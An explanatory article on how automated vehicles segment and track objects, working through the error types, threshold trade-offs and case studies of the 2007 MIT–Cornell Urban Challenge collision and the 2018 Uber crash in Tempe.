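# Object segmentation and tracking errors in automated driving incidents

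## How an automated vehicle separates objects and follows them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, unlike driver assistance, which a human must supervise. Before an ADS can avoid anything, it has to divide raw measurements (laser echoes, radar returns, camera pixels) into separate objects, which is called segmentation, and recognise each object again a moment later, which is called tracking. An estimate of a cyclist's speed depends on both, because the system calculates speed by comparing the cyclist's positions at two times. If one of those positions actually belongs to the parked car next to the cyclist, the estimate is meaningless.

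Both steps can fail even when every sensor works properly. The best-known case is the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the car's software repeatedly discarded the record of her earlier positions.

### One cycle, from sensors to steering

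A conventional ADS runs through the same stages many times a second. Companies rarely publish these stages in full, but the open-source project Autoware does. Its *Perception component reference implementation design* describes the stages of version 2.0.0.

The cycle begins with a lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radars and cameras can add their own data. Two methods then look for objects in parallel. The first is a learned detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples. It draws a box around each object it finds and assigns a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score. Autoware's standard detector keeps boxes that score at least 0.35. The second method, clustering, is cruder. It removes the points that come from the road surface and groups the rest by how close together they are. Because clustering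 doesn't rely on recognizing types of object, it can detect a fallen branch unlike anything in the detector's training data. Its boxes are rough, so Autoware lets a cluster start a new track but ignores the size and orientation estimated from it.

A track is the system's running record of one object's identity, past positions and estimated velocity. The tracker matches new detections to existing tracks (data association), then updates the position and velocity in each track (state estimation). The system next predicts where each object will go. Autoware's default method, for example, extends each tracked object's path along the lanes of a stored map. The planner uses these predicted paths to choose the vehicle's own path and speed.

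Besides the object list, Autoware sends the planner the bare obstacle points and a grid map that marks blind spots. A pedestrian who has dropped off the object list may therefore still appear as a clump of points to stop for. Because these points have no velocity, this backup is much less helpful for someone about to walk into the vehicle's path than for something already in it.

### Where one object ends and the next begins

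The simplest clustering rule assigns two points to the same object if they are closer than a set distance. Any fixed distance will wrongly merge some objects or split others. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Real-time 3D Segmentation*, Held, Guillory and colleagues (2017) report that pedestrians are commonly grouped with a nearby tree, car or building, and that cars are split into front, side and interior. They counted such errors in KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving through the German city of Karlsruhe. For objects within 15 metres, plain distance-based clustering had error rates of 23%, 26% and 40% at three settings, and a better baseline method still had 19.4%.

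Their own method replaces the fixed distance with a comparison of probabilities. Suppose a gap of width d separates two groups of points. The method models the chance of such a gap in two ways:

- inside one object: p(d) = (1/μₛ) · exp(−d/μₛ)
- between two objects: p(d) = (1/μ_D) · exp(−d/μ_D)

Here μₛ is the typical gap inside an object and μ_D the typical gap between objects. The object's class matters a great deal. Held and colleagues suggest that a 15 cm gap is reasonable within a car, but only 3 cm within a person. With those figures as μₛ and an illustrative μ_D of 1 metre, a 20 cm gap is about twice as likely to lie inside one car as between two objects. If the points look like people, the same gap is about 19 times as likely to separate two people as to lie inside one person.

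The method also uses evidence from earlier frames, so it still treats two people as separate objects when they brush shoulders if they were apart a second earlier. Combining distance, class and history reduced the error rate from 19.4% to 10.2%. The downstream tracker also made 25% fewer identity switches, in which one object's measurements are assigned to another object's track. The improvement depended heavily on correct classification. Segmentation errors fell by 48.4% for objects that the software classified correctly, but by only 5.8% for the others.

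Occlusion, where one object blocks the sensor's view of another, can make one object look like two. A lamp post in front of a lorry, for example, leaves a strip of the lorry without points, so the clustering step splits the lorry in two. *Towards Multi-Object Detection and Tracking in Urban Scenario under Uncertainties* (2018) describes a repair in which the tracker predicts where the lorry's full-sized box should now be, and the software joins any clusters that fall largely inside it. This can also join a neighbouring object that stands inside the predicted box, so the method compares the size of the joined cluster with the predicted size before accepting it. Segmentation and tracking therefore depend on each other, and a bad track in one frame can produce a bad segment in the next.

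Learned detectors now do much of the work that clustering used to do, but they make related mistakes. They tend to produce several overlapping boxes for one object. The usual cleanup step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any that overlap it too much, which can remove the box for a second pedestrian standing close to the first.

### The tracking loop

NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026), a model that reconstructs driving scenes from video, pairs a new neural network with a Kalman filter and Hungarian matching, two classical techniques that most trackers of this kind still use. Because *Foundation4D* works on recordings, it can rejoin broken tracks in a second pass and correct earlier observations using later ones, which a car in traffic would not yet have.

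The loop starts by moving every track forward to the time of the new measurements. In one dimension, with position x, velocity v and a time step dt, the prediction is

x′ = x + v·dt

A pedestrian at 10.00 m who walks at 1.5 m/s should be at 10.15 m a tenth of a second later. This prediction assumes constant velocity, which is a fair assumption over a tenth of a second but a poor one over two seconds.

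Next the tracker rules out implausible pairs, a step known as gating. In Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, a detection may lie at most 2 to 5 metres from the predicted position, depending on the classes involved. The tracker also limits the object's area and its Mahalanobis distance, which is distance measured in units of the track's uncertainty. A table allows matches among cars, trucks, buses and trailers, and among pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles, but not between the two groups.

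The tracker then assigns the remaining detections so that the total mismatch between predictions and detections is as low as possible. Suppose it predicts pedestrian A at 10.0 m and pedestrian B at 10.5 m, and new detections arrive at 10.4 m and 11.1 m. Matching the closest pair first gives B the detection at 10.4 m, 0.1 m away, and leaves A with the one at 11.1 m, for a total of 1.2 m. Giving A the detection at 10.4 m and B the one at 11.1 m lowers the total to 1.0 m. The Hungarian algorithm finds this lowest-total assignment without trying every combination. However, Pang, Li and Wang (2021) found in *SimpleTrack* that closest-first matching did better when mismatch was measured as plain distance, and they suspect that a few far-off detections can distort the lowest-total assignment.

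Once a detection has a track, the Kalman filter blends prediction and measurement. With z for the measured position,

x = x′ + K·(z − x′)

The gain K lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the measurement becomes more reliable relative to the prediction. If the pedestrian's predicted position is 10.15 m, the measured position is 10.25 m and K is 0.5, the new estimate is 10.20 m. The filter also uses the difference between the two positions to correct the velocity, so a misplaced detection introduces errors into both the position and speed estimates.

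Some detections match no track, and some tracks match no detection. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026) review the usual rules for handling both in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*. An unmatched detection starts a tentative track, often only if its score exceeds a higher threshold than the tracker uses for existing tracks. The track is confirmed after a set number of matches. If a track goes unmatched, the tracker keeps predicting its motion for a set time, then deletes it if there is still no match. Autoware's default time limit is 1.0 second.

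### Six kinds of error

| Error | What goes wrong | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Split | One real object appears as two or more | A lamp post blocks the middle of a lorry, and the system reports two vehicles |
| Merge | Two or more real objects appear as one | A pedestrian beside a parked car disappears into the car's box |
| Identity switch | An object's measurements pass to a different track | Two cyclists cross paths, and each inherits the other's direction |
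| Lost track | The system drops a track although the object is still there | A child walks behind a van, and the track ends before the child comes out |
| Phantom object | A track exists with no real object behind it | Points from a speed bump look like an obstacle, and the car brakes |
| History discarded | The object stays on the list, but the system ignores its past positions | A rider steps off a bicycle, the class changes, and the system treats a moving person as stationary |

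A merge does more damage than the table suggests, and a small calculation shows why. A parked car is 4.5 m long, and the tracker has its centre fixed and its speed at zero. A pedestrian walks up and stops a metre behind the rear bumper. In the next frame, a tenth of a second later, the pedestrian's points join the car's segment. The box grows from 4.5 m to 5.5 m, all of it at the rear, so its centre moves back by half the growth, 0.5 m. The apparent speed is

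0.5 m ÷ 0.1 s = 5 m/s

or 18 km/h. The parked car seems to be reversing. The Kalman filter softens the jump: if it passes on 40% of the apparent change in velocity, the track shows 2 m/s, and a prediction two seconds ahead puts the car 4 m from where it actually stands. When the pedestrian steps away, the box shrinks, the centre jumps forward again and the car seems to pull out. Throughout all this the pedestrian, the only one who might really move, has no track at all.

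The usual way of scoring such errors can miss one of the two objects in a merge. Held and colleagues count an object as merged when its own points make up less than half of the segment that contains it. If the car has 600 points and the pedestrian has 60, the pedestrian makes up 9% of the joint segment and counts as merged, while the car makes up 91% and counts as correct, although the car is the one that has acquired a false velocity.

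Splitting one lorry into two objects produces false motion in the same way. The centre of each part differs from the centre of the whole lorry, and it shifts as the gap between the parts moves along the lorry's side.

A lost track can also lead to what a benchmark counts as an identity switch. Pang and colleagues examined every identity switch their tracker made on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large public set of driving recordings. In 95% of the vehicle cases and 91% of the pedestrian cases, the tracker had ended a track too early and started a new one when it detected the object again, rather than confusing two objects. Often the track had ended because the object had few lidar points or had passed behind something. A new track starts with one position and no usable speed estimate, so the practical harm is the same as when the system discards an object's history.

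Designers can reduce that harm. Autoware runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model on the same object at once, so the track survives if the object's class changes between the two. In its default matching table, however, a detection of unknown class can be matched only to a track of unknown class, so an object whose label flickers between "car" and "unknown" may need a new track. By default, the tracker also estimates the velocity of unknown objects but does not pass it on.

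### The trade-off behind every threshold

Nearly every setting so far (the score a detection needs, the hits needed to confirm a track, the seconds before a track is deleted) involves a tradeoff between false alarms and misses. Autoware's *Tuning perception* gives an example from a hilly university campus. With the default settings, ground removal left in points from speed bumps, and the vehicle stopped with no obstacle ahead. The guide recommends raising the steepest slope that counts as ground from 10 to 30 degrees, and the minimum height of an obstacle point from 20 to 30 cm. It warns that both changes can also remove real obstacle points, which means a low object on the road may be removed along with the speed bump.

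Detector output poses the same problem on a larger scale. Detectors over-report so that they miss few objects, and on the Waymo recordings only 10.8% of the raw vehicle boxes that Pang and colleagues started from were correct. Stricter removal of overlapping boxes discarded half of them and nearly doubled the correct share, to 21.1%. That is a good result for a filter, but it also reduced the proportion of real vehicles found from 78% to 74%.

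Waiting for confirmation delays tracking, and the delay is longest for the objects that are hardest to detect. Suppose a tracker must detect an object in three consecutive frames to confirm it, at ten frames a second. If false detections occurred at random in 5% of frames, the chance of three in a row at a given spot would be about 1 in 8,000. A pedestrian detected in 95% of frames would be confirmed after 3.3 frames on average. One detected in only 70% of frames, perhaps because it is dark or a car is half hiding them, would take 6.4 frames, and a vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers nearly 10 metres in that time. Real false detections are not always random, however. A speed bump can cause the same false detection in every frame, and a longer wait would not remove it. When Yang and colleagues lowered the requirement from three frames to two, tracking improved slightly on all three of their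 benchmarks. Those benchmarks are videos of pedestrians and dancers, where a false track cannot make a vehicle brake unnecessarily.

Deciding when to delete a track involves the same choice in reverse. *Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) kept the tracks of vanished objects by prediction alone, and avoided 96% of the vehicle identity switches caused by ending tracks too early. This works well for a pedestrian who is briefly hidden behind a van, but if the pedestrian turns back while hidden, the system will keep predicting a person walking ahead at, for example, 1.5 m/s where there is no one.

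Pang and colleagues partly solved this dilemma. They give the example of an object whose detections score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 in five successive frames. A tracker that ignores everything below 0.5 has no match in frames three and four, so it deletes the track and starts a new one in frame five. Their version accepts scores down to 0.1, but only where the weak detection agrees with the predicted position of an existing track, because a weak detection is much better evidence of an object when it appears in the expected place. The weak detection keeps the track alive, but the filter does not use it to update the motion. It also cannot start a track, so the method does not help with an object whose detections have been weak from the start. Identity switches fell by more than half for pedestrians and by more than four fifths for vehicles, with no loss of overall accuracy.

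Needless braking also endangers people behind the vehicle. In March 2025, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled 258 vehicles whose software could brake hard without warning (Claims Journal, 2025). US regulators had opened an investigation after two motorcyclists were injured in rear-end collisions with braking Zoox vehicles. The report does not attribute the braking to phantom objects, but phantom objects can cause the same kind of braking. Lowering every detection threshold to protect pedestrians therefore shifts some of the risk to people behind the vehicle.

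### What "root cause" can mean

Sources can differ on whether a tracking error caused a crash. The NTSB issues a finding of "probable cause" and a list of contributing factors. For the Tempe crash, it found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The probable cause does not include the discarded tracking history, although the agency's technical report documents it in detail. The test car relied on the operator to catch software failures, and the finding concerns that safeguard, which should have worked. A count of software-caused crashes based on probable-cause statements would therefore leave out the Tempe crash.

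A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must describe the defect and its remedy in a recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The description may give only the vehicle's behaviour, not its cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), the defect is that Zoox vehicles "crossed the lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections". A merged object, a bad prediction or a planned path that cut the corner could each lead to that.

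Engineers usually use a third meaning, that the crash would not have happened without the error. This is the most useful test for judging perception, but several failures can pass it at once. If an attentive operator would have prevented a crash, and correct tracking would have prevented it too, then each lapse was necessary and neither was the only cause. A yes-or-no answer also leaves out severity. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 7 m/s² needs almost 29 metres to stop. If the system recovers its lost track of a pedestrian with 20 metres to go, the car still hits them, but at about 11 m/s, which they are more likely to survive.

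The test also requires changing only one thing, which companies seldom do. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a later version of its software and told the NTSB that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The later version kept an object's history when its class changed, but it also handled emergencies differently and included other changes, so the replay doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tracking fix.

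## The collision of two robot cars in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge

On 3 November 2007, eleven driverless cars competed in the Urban Challenge, a race run by the US defence research agency DARPA on a closed course at a former air force base in Victorville, California. The cars had to follow California's traffic rules and share the course with human-driven cars. About four and a half hours into the race, MIT's car Talos, a Land Rover, and Cornell's car Skynet, a Chevrolet Tahoe, collided at a junction at little more than walking pace. Both cars were scraped but finished the race.

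DARPA's director said afterwards that officials had not determined which team was at fault, according to MIT Technology Review's *MIT comes in fourth at Urban Challenge plays by different rules* (2007). The two teams then compared their vehicles' logs. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) reconstructed what each car's software had recorded about the other and why each car moved when it did.

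### At the junction

Skynet was the first to reach the end of George Boulevard, where it had to turn onto a one-way oval called Main Circuit. Its chase vehicle, whose DARPA driver could pause Skynet by radio, was behind it, followed by Talos. Skynet drove about two car lengths into the junction and stopped. It backed up almost to the stop line, edged forward and stopped again.

Talos squeezed past the chase vehicle on the left, waited while Skynet reversed over the spot Talos was aiming for, and then drove up to the stop line. Its software detected no traffic approaching from the left and planned a path around Skynet. Talos had pulled alongside Skynet and was turning right into the exit lane when Skynet moved forward at about 1.5 m/s.

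| Time relative to impact | Talos | Skynet |
|---|---|---|
| −1 s | Passing on Skynet's left | Starts to track Talos as a moving object |
| −0.55 s | Planner finds that its path is no longer safe and searches for another | Still driving forward |
| −0.5 s | Still searching | Loses Talos, now too close to sense correctly, and assumes that it keeps its speed and heading |
| −0.4 s | Coasts; DARPA pauses the car | No reaction |
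| 0 | Hits at 1.5 m/s, down from about 2 m/s | Same speed and heading as before |
| +0.75 s | At rest | Slowing quickly to a stop |

### Why Talos treated a moving car as a fixed object

Talos's software grouped nearby lidar points into chunks fifteen times a second, matched them with the chunks from the previous cycle, and estimated their velocities from how far they had moved. It then sorted everything into static obstacles, which had only a position and a size, and moving tracks, which also had a velocity. It had no category for cars. An object had to exceed 3 m/s to count as moving. Skynet was travelling at half that speed, so it appeared as a cluster of static obstacles.

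The team had a good reason for setting the threshold so high. As a lidar moves, it reaches different parts of an object, which makes the object look as if it is moving. Suppose Talos comes up behind a parked car 5 m long. At first the laser pulses reach only the rear bumper, so the centre of the measured points lies there. As Talos draws alongside, the pulses also reach the car's side, and the centre shifts forward by up to 2.5 m. If that takes two seconds, the parked car seems to move forward at 1.25 m/s, which is hard to distinguish from Skynet's real 1.5 m/s. Averaging over more frames doesn't remove the error, because the shift is in the same direction in every frame.

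A narrow gap between nearby objects causes a worse version of the problem. The lidar detects only a small patch of the wall behind the gap, and the patch slides along the wall as the car drives. Fletcher and colleagues show a case from Talos's data in which such a patch looked just like a fast-approaching vehicle. The high threshold meant that Talos mistook stationary objects for moving ones less often, but also that it made no forecast for anything slow.

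The label mattered because the software marked off a no-go area in front of moving tracks but not static obstacles. This area grew with the object's speed. Talos normally also kept a stand-off distance from obstacles in its lane, but not inside junctions, where the team had assumed that obstacles would be signposts, traffic islands or overhanging trees. As Skynet crept forward, the cluster changed shape slightly between cycles, but so did the clusters for the concrete barriers that Talos had been driving past all day.

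Earlier versions of the software tried to recognise cars by their size and position in the lane. During a DARPA visit in June 2007, sensor noise made Talos briefly lose track of a waiting car. When the car reappeared it had a new identity number, so Talos treated it as a new arrival at the junction and drove off out of turn. The team responded by dropping the vehicle class and sorting objects by motion alone. In a preprint of the study, Fletcher and colleagues explain that detecting motion was much easier than detecting cars, and that relying on size alone had produced many false detections of cars in cluttered streets. This change left the software unable to represent a car that had stopped and might start again.

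The same weakness showed up in two other encounters that day. About an hour and a half before the Skynet collision, Talos tried to drive between a fence and Caroline, another team's robot, which was rolling slowly towards it. Talos's software treated Caroline as static and kept planning new paths around it until the two touched. Later in the race, Talos turned across the path of a robot called Ben, which its software had also classed as a static obstacle while Ben crept into the junction. Together with the Skynet collision, these account for three of the seven collisions and close calls between robots that Fletcher and colleagues list, too many to attribute to a chance error in a single frame.

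### How Skynet came to brake for nothing

Skynet's software handled data association quite differently. It estimated two things together: which measurement belonged to which object (N), and where the objects were and how they moved (X), given all the measurements so far (Z). The team split the problem in two:

p(N, X | Z) = p(N | Z) · p(X | N, Z)

The second factor is easier to compute because, once the assignments are fixed, each object can be tracked with its own Kalman filter. For the first factor, Skynet used a particle filter, a method that draws many random guesses and favours those that fit the data best. Each guess covered the number of objects as well as the assignments, so a wrong guess could attribute a few stray returns to an additional object standing on empty road.

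The junction made errors more likely. Skynet's software had built its lane by joining DARPA's GPS waypoints with straight lines, which cut off much of the real road in a sharp turn, and concrete barriers took up a good part of what remained. The car had to drive close to the barriers, and its lasers and radars produced more false detections within 1.5 m of an obstacle. Small changes in how the barrier's points clustered made the planned path look blocked for a cycle or two, and Skynet braked briefly each time.

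Then an assignment error put a phantom obstacle partway into the lane, and Skynet braked hard. The software couldn't delete the phantom until it had gathered enough evidence that nothing was there, which took about two seconds. By then the planner had declared the lane blocked and started a recovery routine, which it ran ten times during the six-hour race. The first step here was to reverse. *The MIT–Cornell Collision* gives the distance Skynet reversed as about three car lengths in its description of the events as seen from outside, but as one in its account of Skynet's software.

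Even after the phantom disappeared, the recovery routine went on to ignore small obstacles and, after more noise in the laser data, lane boundaries too. Skynet still found no path, and a rule against endless loops prevented it from reversing again, so it waited. Just as Talos pulled out to pass, another slight change in the clustering made the path look clear, and Skynet set off. Segmentation noise thus contributed to both the stop and the ill-timed restart. *Tightly Integrated Perception and Planning in Intelligent Robotics*, which describes a later research project, reports more generally that in the Urban Challenge, small perception mistakes spread into the planners and caused near misses and minor accidents.

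Skynet had little chance to detect Talos. Its side lasers scanned in a vertical plane, which gave a poor estimate of position and none of velocity, so it began to track Talos as a moving object only when Talos came into view of the front lasers. Before that, the planner had disregarded Talos because it was outside Skynet's lane, although Skynet had just stopped keeping to that lane.

### How much the perception faults explain

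Fletcher and colleagues name seven contributing factors without ranking them. Besides Talos's failure to track slow objects and Skynet's phantom obstacles, they list each car's failure to allow for what the other might do, each car's rigid handling of lanes, and a software bug. The bug made Talos's lane 3 m too wide on the left. Without it, Talos would have had to queue behind the chase vehicle, and there would have been no collision. The study covers the bug only briefly because it shows only a gap in testing, but the bug was as necessary to the crash as any other factor.

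Talos's perception error probably contributed more to the collision than Skynet's. The study concludes that Talos would have given way if Skynet had been moving faster than 3 m/s, and Talos had given way to a robot called Odin earlier in the race. Skynet's error, detecting a phantom obstacle, came earlier in the sequence of events. Without it, Skynet might have cleared the junction before Talos arrived, but it had also been stopping and starting through the turn for other reasons.

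Even a perfect tracker would not have kept Talos from starting to pass, because Skynet was stationary at that point and the correct estimate of its speed was zero. Talos did not account for the likelihood that a car stopped in the middle of a junction would move. Human drivers expect this and leave room for it. Earlier in the race, the driver of a chase vehicle had mounted the kerb to keep clear of Skynet while it was paused, although there was enough road to get by.

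Better tracking could have helped once Skynet set off, because a slow car needs little warning to stop. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 2 m/s stops in about 0.3 m. Talos covered roughly a metre between its planner losing its safe path and the impact, and it slowed by only about 0.5 m/s. An earlier warning would have made a collision less likely but would not have ruled it out, since brakes take time to respond and Skynet could have driven into a stationary Talos anyway.

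The lane rules made matters worse in the last moments. Talos cut in close because its planner required it to enter the exit lane at a shallow angle. Both teams had tuned their cars to get into lane quickly, for cases such as a qualifying test with heavy oncoming traffic, but Main Circuit was one-way. When no safe path was left, Talos's emergency plan was to brake while keeping the steering from its last good path, which curved towards Skynet.

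The inability to track slow objects was probably necessary for this collision, but it contributed only because the planner treated "static" objects as if they would stay put. A planner that left more room around stopped vehicles could have tolerated the same error.

### What the teams proposed

For perception, Fletcher and colleagues suggest combining two approaches that MIT had tried separately: recognising vehicles by appearance and tracking whatever moves. They ran a vehicle detector on Talos's recorded data, and it found both Skynet and the chase vehicle, but only in a fraction of the frames and with false detections among the trees. The detector was too unreliable to use alone, but it might have been good enough to start a track and reserve space in front of Skynet. Several other teams had used a simpler method, a flag that marked a stopped object as a vehicle if it had ever moved, but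 this fails for a car that has stood still since it came into view.

None of this shows when a stopped car will start moving. To address that, the study proposes either generous exclusion areas or radio messages that give each vehicle's planned movements. The traffic drivers in the race could not make eye contact with a robot, so they began watching its front wheels. Radio would be a better signal, but the study acknowledges that many vehicles would not carry the equipment and that some would send inaccurate data.

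Their proposals for planning are more modest and probably easier to carry out. They suggest that in an emergency, avoiding a collision should take priority over staying in lane. Maps could also record how close oncoming traffic is and whether the shoulder is drivable, so that a car can determine which lane boundaries are dangerous to cross. This would require maps accurate enough to trust with people's lives.

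Havlak and Campbell (2013), two Cornell researchers, one of whom was an author of the joint study, later tested another remedy. *Discrete and Continuous, Probabilistic Anticipation for Autonomous Robots in Urban Environments* presents an algorithm that predicts a range of possible futures for each tracked vehicle, including different routes through a junction. They count the Talos–Skynet crash among several incidents in the race that raised safety concerns about planners that mostly react and replan quickly, and they applied the algorithm to the crash to demonstrate a potential safety gain. The crash is a single case chosen in hindsight, and the algorithm depends on a tracker, so it cannot predict the motion of a vehicle that the tracker reports as a group of static obstacles.

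### Two sets of logs

Either car's log alone would have supported a one-sided account of the collision. In Talos's data, a stationary obstacle backs up for no apparent reason and later moves into a path that had been clear. In Skynet's, a vehicle from outside the lane appears a second before impact and cuts in. Video of the junction could not have shown the phantom object, which existed only in Skynet's software, or the 3 m/s threshold, which existed only in Talos's. Researchers also used the recorded sensor data to test one remedy, the vehicle detector, on the actual event. MIT published its race logs and the software for viewing them.

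The teams that built the cars also investigated the collision, which is a reason for caution, though each could check its account against the other's data. Better information substantially changed the same study's explanation of another incident, in which Ben nearly merged into Knight Rider, a robot that DARPA paused in the lane ahead. In the preprint, Fletcher and colleagues wrote that Ben's software was not built for that situation and had changed lanes without accounting for the stopped car. In the journal version, where they thank a member of Ben's team for information, they wrote that Ben had found enough space and begun to merge before DARPA stopped Knight Rider in front of it.

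## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose tracking history was repeatedly discarded

The software in Uber's test car detected a woman walking across a road in Tempe 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. It could estimate a pedestrian's speed from earlier positions, but it kept discarding hers. Talos's software had made a similar error eleven years earlier, when it recorded a moving car as a set of fixed obstacles and Talos hit the car.

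Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental ADS was driving north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph (20 m/s). One operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The pedestrian, a 49-year-old woman, was pushing a bicycle from the median on the car's left towards the right-hand kerb, at a place without a crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

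### What the software recorded

The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reproduces the main entries from the car's log. The system kept each class and prediction until the next entry.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later entries) | Static |
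| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Ahead in the left lane, next to the car's own |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and ahead in the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Ahead in the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The car's radar and lidar detected the woman well before she became visible in the video from its forward cameras. The radar first detected her when she was about 107 metres away, and the ADS tracked her until the crash and reported no sensor faults. In the video, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

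Some of the predictions had her standing still, and others had her moving along the left lane in the same direction as the car. Neither would have brought her in front of the car, but she was actually crossing its path almost at a right angle.

### How a change of class erased her movement

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the object's tracking history and goal. The goal depended on the object's class and location. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would normally continue along that lane. When the class changed, the software stopped using the positions it had recorded under the old class and made its next prediction from only the latest position and whatever goal came with the new class.

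For some objects, the software had no goal to fall back on. It treated anything classified as "other" as static and considered it a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict that they would cross the road, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

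The software first discarded the woman's tracking history 5.2 seconds before impact. The radar had estimated her speed at 5.6 seconds, but when the lidar detected her, the software treated her as a new object with no known velocity. The effect is clearest in the log around four seconds before impact. At 4.2 seconds her class changed to vehicle, and without any history the software predicted a stationary vehicle. By 3.9 seconds the class had lasted long enough for the software to detect movement, and it predicted a vehicle driving along the left lane. At 3.8 seconds the class began to switch back and forth, and the software discarded the history again.

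The NTSB's wording leaves some doubt about whether the tracker kept the pedestrian's track or replaced it when the object's class changed. Its technical report describes an object whose history "is no longer considered" in prediction, which suggests that the track survived. According to the final report, the ADS perceived the pedestrian as a new object at each change of class, which sounds more like the track was lost and replaced. The predictor had no usable history in either case.

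Unstable labels are common enough that designers should expect them. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025), a test of roadside lidars, includes a track that continued even though its label passed through several classes while the estimate of the object's size was still growing. Using the label that applied for most of each track gave the right class for 47 of 48 objects. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the lidar, who looked as narrow as a pedestrian. The study suggests giving the classifier a memory so that a few odd frames cannot outweigh the rest of the track. A person walking beside a bicycle is probably harder to label than most objects, because the pair matches neither a typical pedestrian nor a typical cyclist.

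Safety engineers criticised Uber's design as soon as the press reported it. In a mailing-list exchange, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (Driscoll, 2019), Kevin Driscoll asked why developers cared so much about classifying objects when the car mainly needs to know whether something is safe to hit, as blown snow or a plastic bag would be. He was replying to Peter Ladkin, who had pointed out that the rule of discarding tracking history prevented a simple safeguard, which was to recognise that an object is moving and the car is about to hit it, whatever it is. Ladkin thought a proper hazard analysis would have exposed this. Driscoll goes a little too far, since a stationary pedestrian is more likely than a litter bin to move into the road, but the software did not need to classify the woman to measure how fast she was walking.

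### When braking had to start

Uber limited the car's automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², which could build up no faster than 5 m/s³ (the jerk limit). The NTSB does not calculate when the car would have had to start braking, but its figures are enough to estimate this.

At 45 mph the car travels at 20.1 m/s. Reaching full braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds. In that time the car covers

20.1 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 = 25.9 m

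and slows by only 4.9 m/s, to 15.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed at 7 m/s² takes another

15.2² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.5 m

The total stopping distance is about 42 metres, of which the jerk limit accounts for about 13. The car covered 42 metres in 2.1 seconds, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop short of the woman. It may have had to start one or two tenths of a second earlier, because it was already slowing slightly for a planned right turn.

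At that deadline, the software was predicting a bicycle travelling ahead in the left lane, which gave the planner no reason to brake. That prediction lasted until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software reclassified the woman as "other" and treated her as a static object partly in the car's lane. The planner then found a path around her to the right, the direction she was walking, and within 0.3 seconds she had blocked it. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, 0.9 seconds after the deadline.

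### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required harder braking than the two limits allowed. It responded first with "action suppression", holding back the braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when the suppression began.

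If the hazard remained after one second, there were two possibilities:

- If braking within the limits could now prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
- If it could not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It did not brake hard merely to reduce the force of the impact.

The car was unlikely to brake hard under this scheme. Suppression began only when braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision, and a second later the car would be even closer to the obstacle. Unless the obstacle moved away or turned out to be harmless, the software would issue the alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit the woman.

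Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. The company's stated aim was to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to the NTSB's preliminary account, as reported by METRO Magazine. The concern was reasonable, because needless braking makes rear-end collisions more likely, as Ladkin noted. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the ADS was driving, though the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression might be reasonable in an experimental system, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing more dangerous.

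The second during which the system suppressed braking probably made less difference than it first appears to. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 21 metres from the woman. If it had braked immediately, the jerk limit would have kept the braking weak for most of that distance, and the car would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 25 mph. The car itself could brake harder still. Tempe police determined that it could average 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², at the site, which would have stopped it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so a light impact would still have been possible. But the brakes and tyres could have brought the car almost to a stop, so the warning came too late mainly because of the limits in the software.

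### The backups

Uber had arranged for the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands. Ladkin defended the general idea of disabling one system, because engineers who run two safety systems side by side have to analyse every way the systems might interact. The NTSB objected that Uber had removed one layer of protection without fully replacing it.

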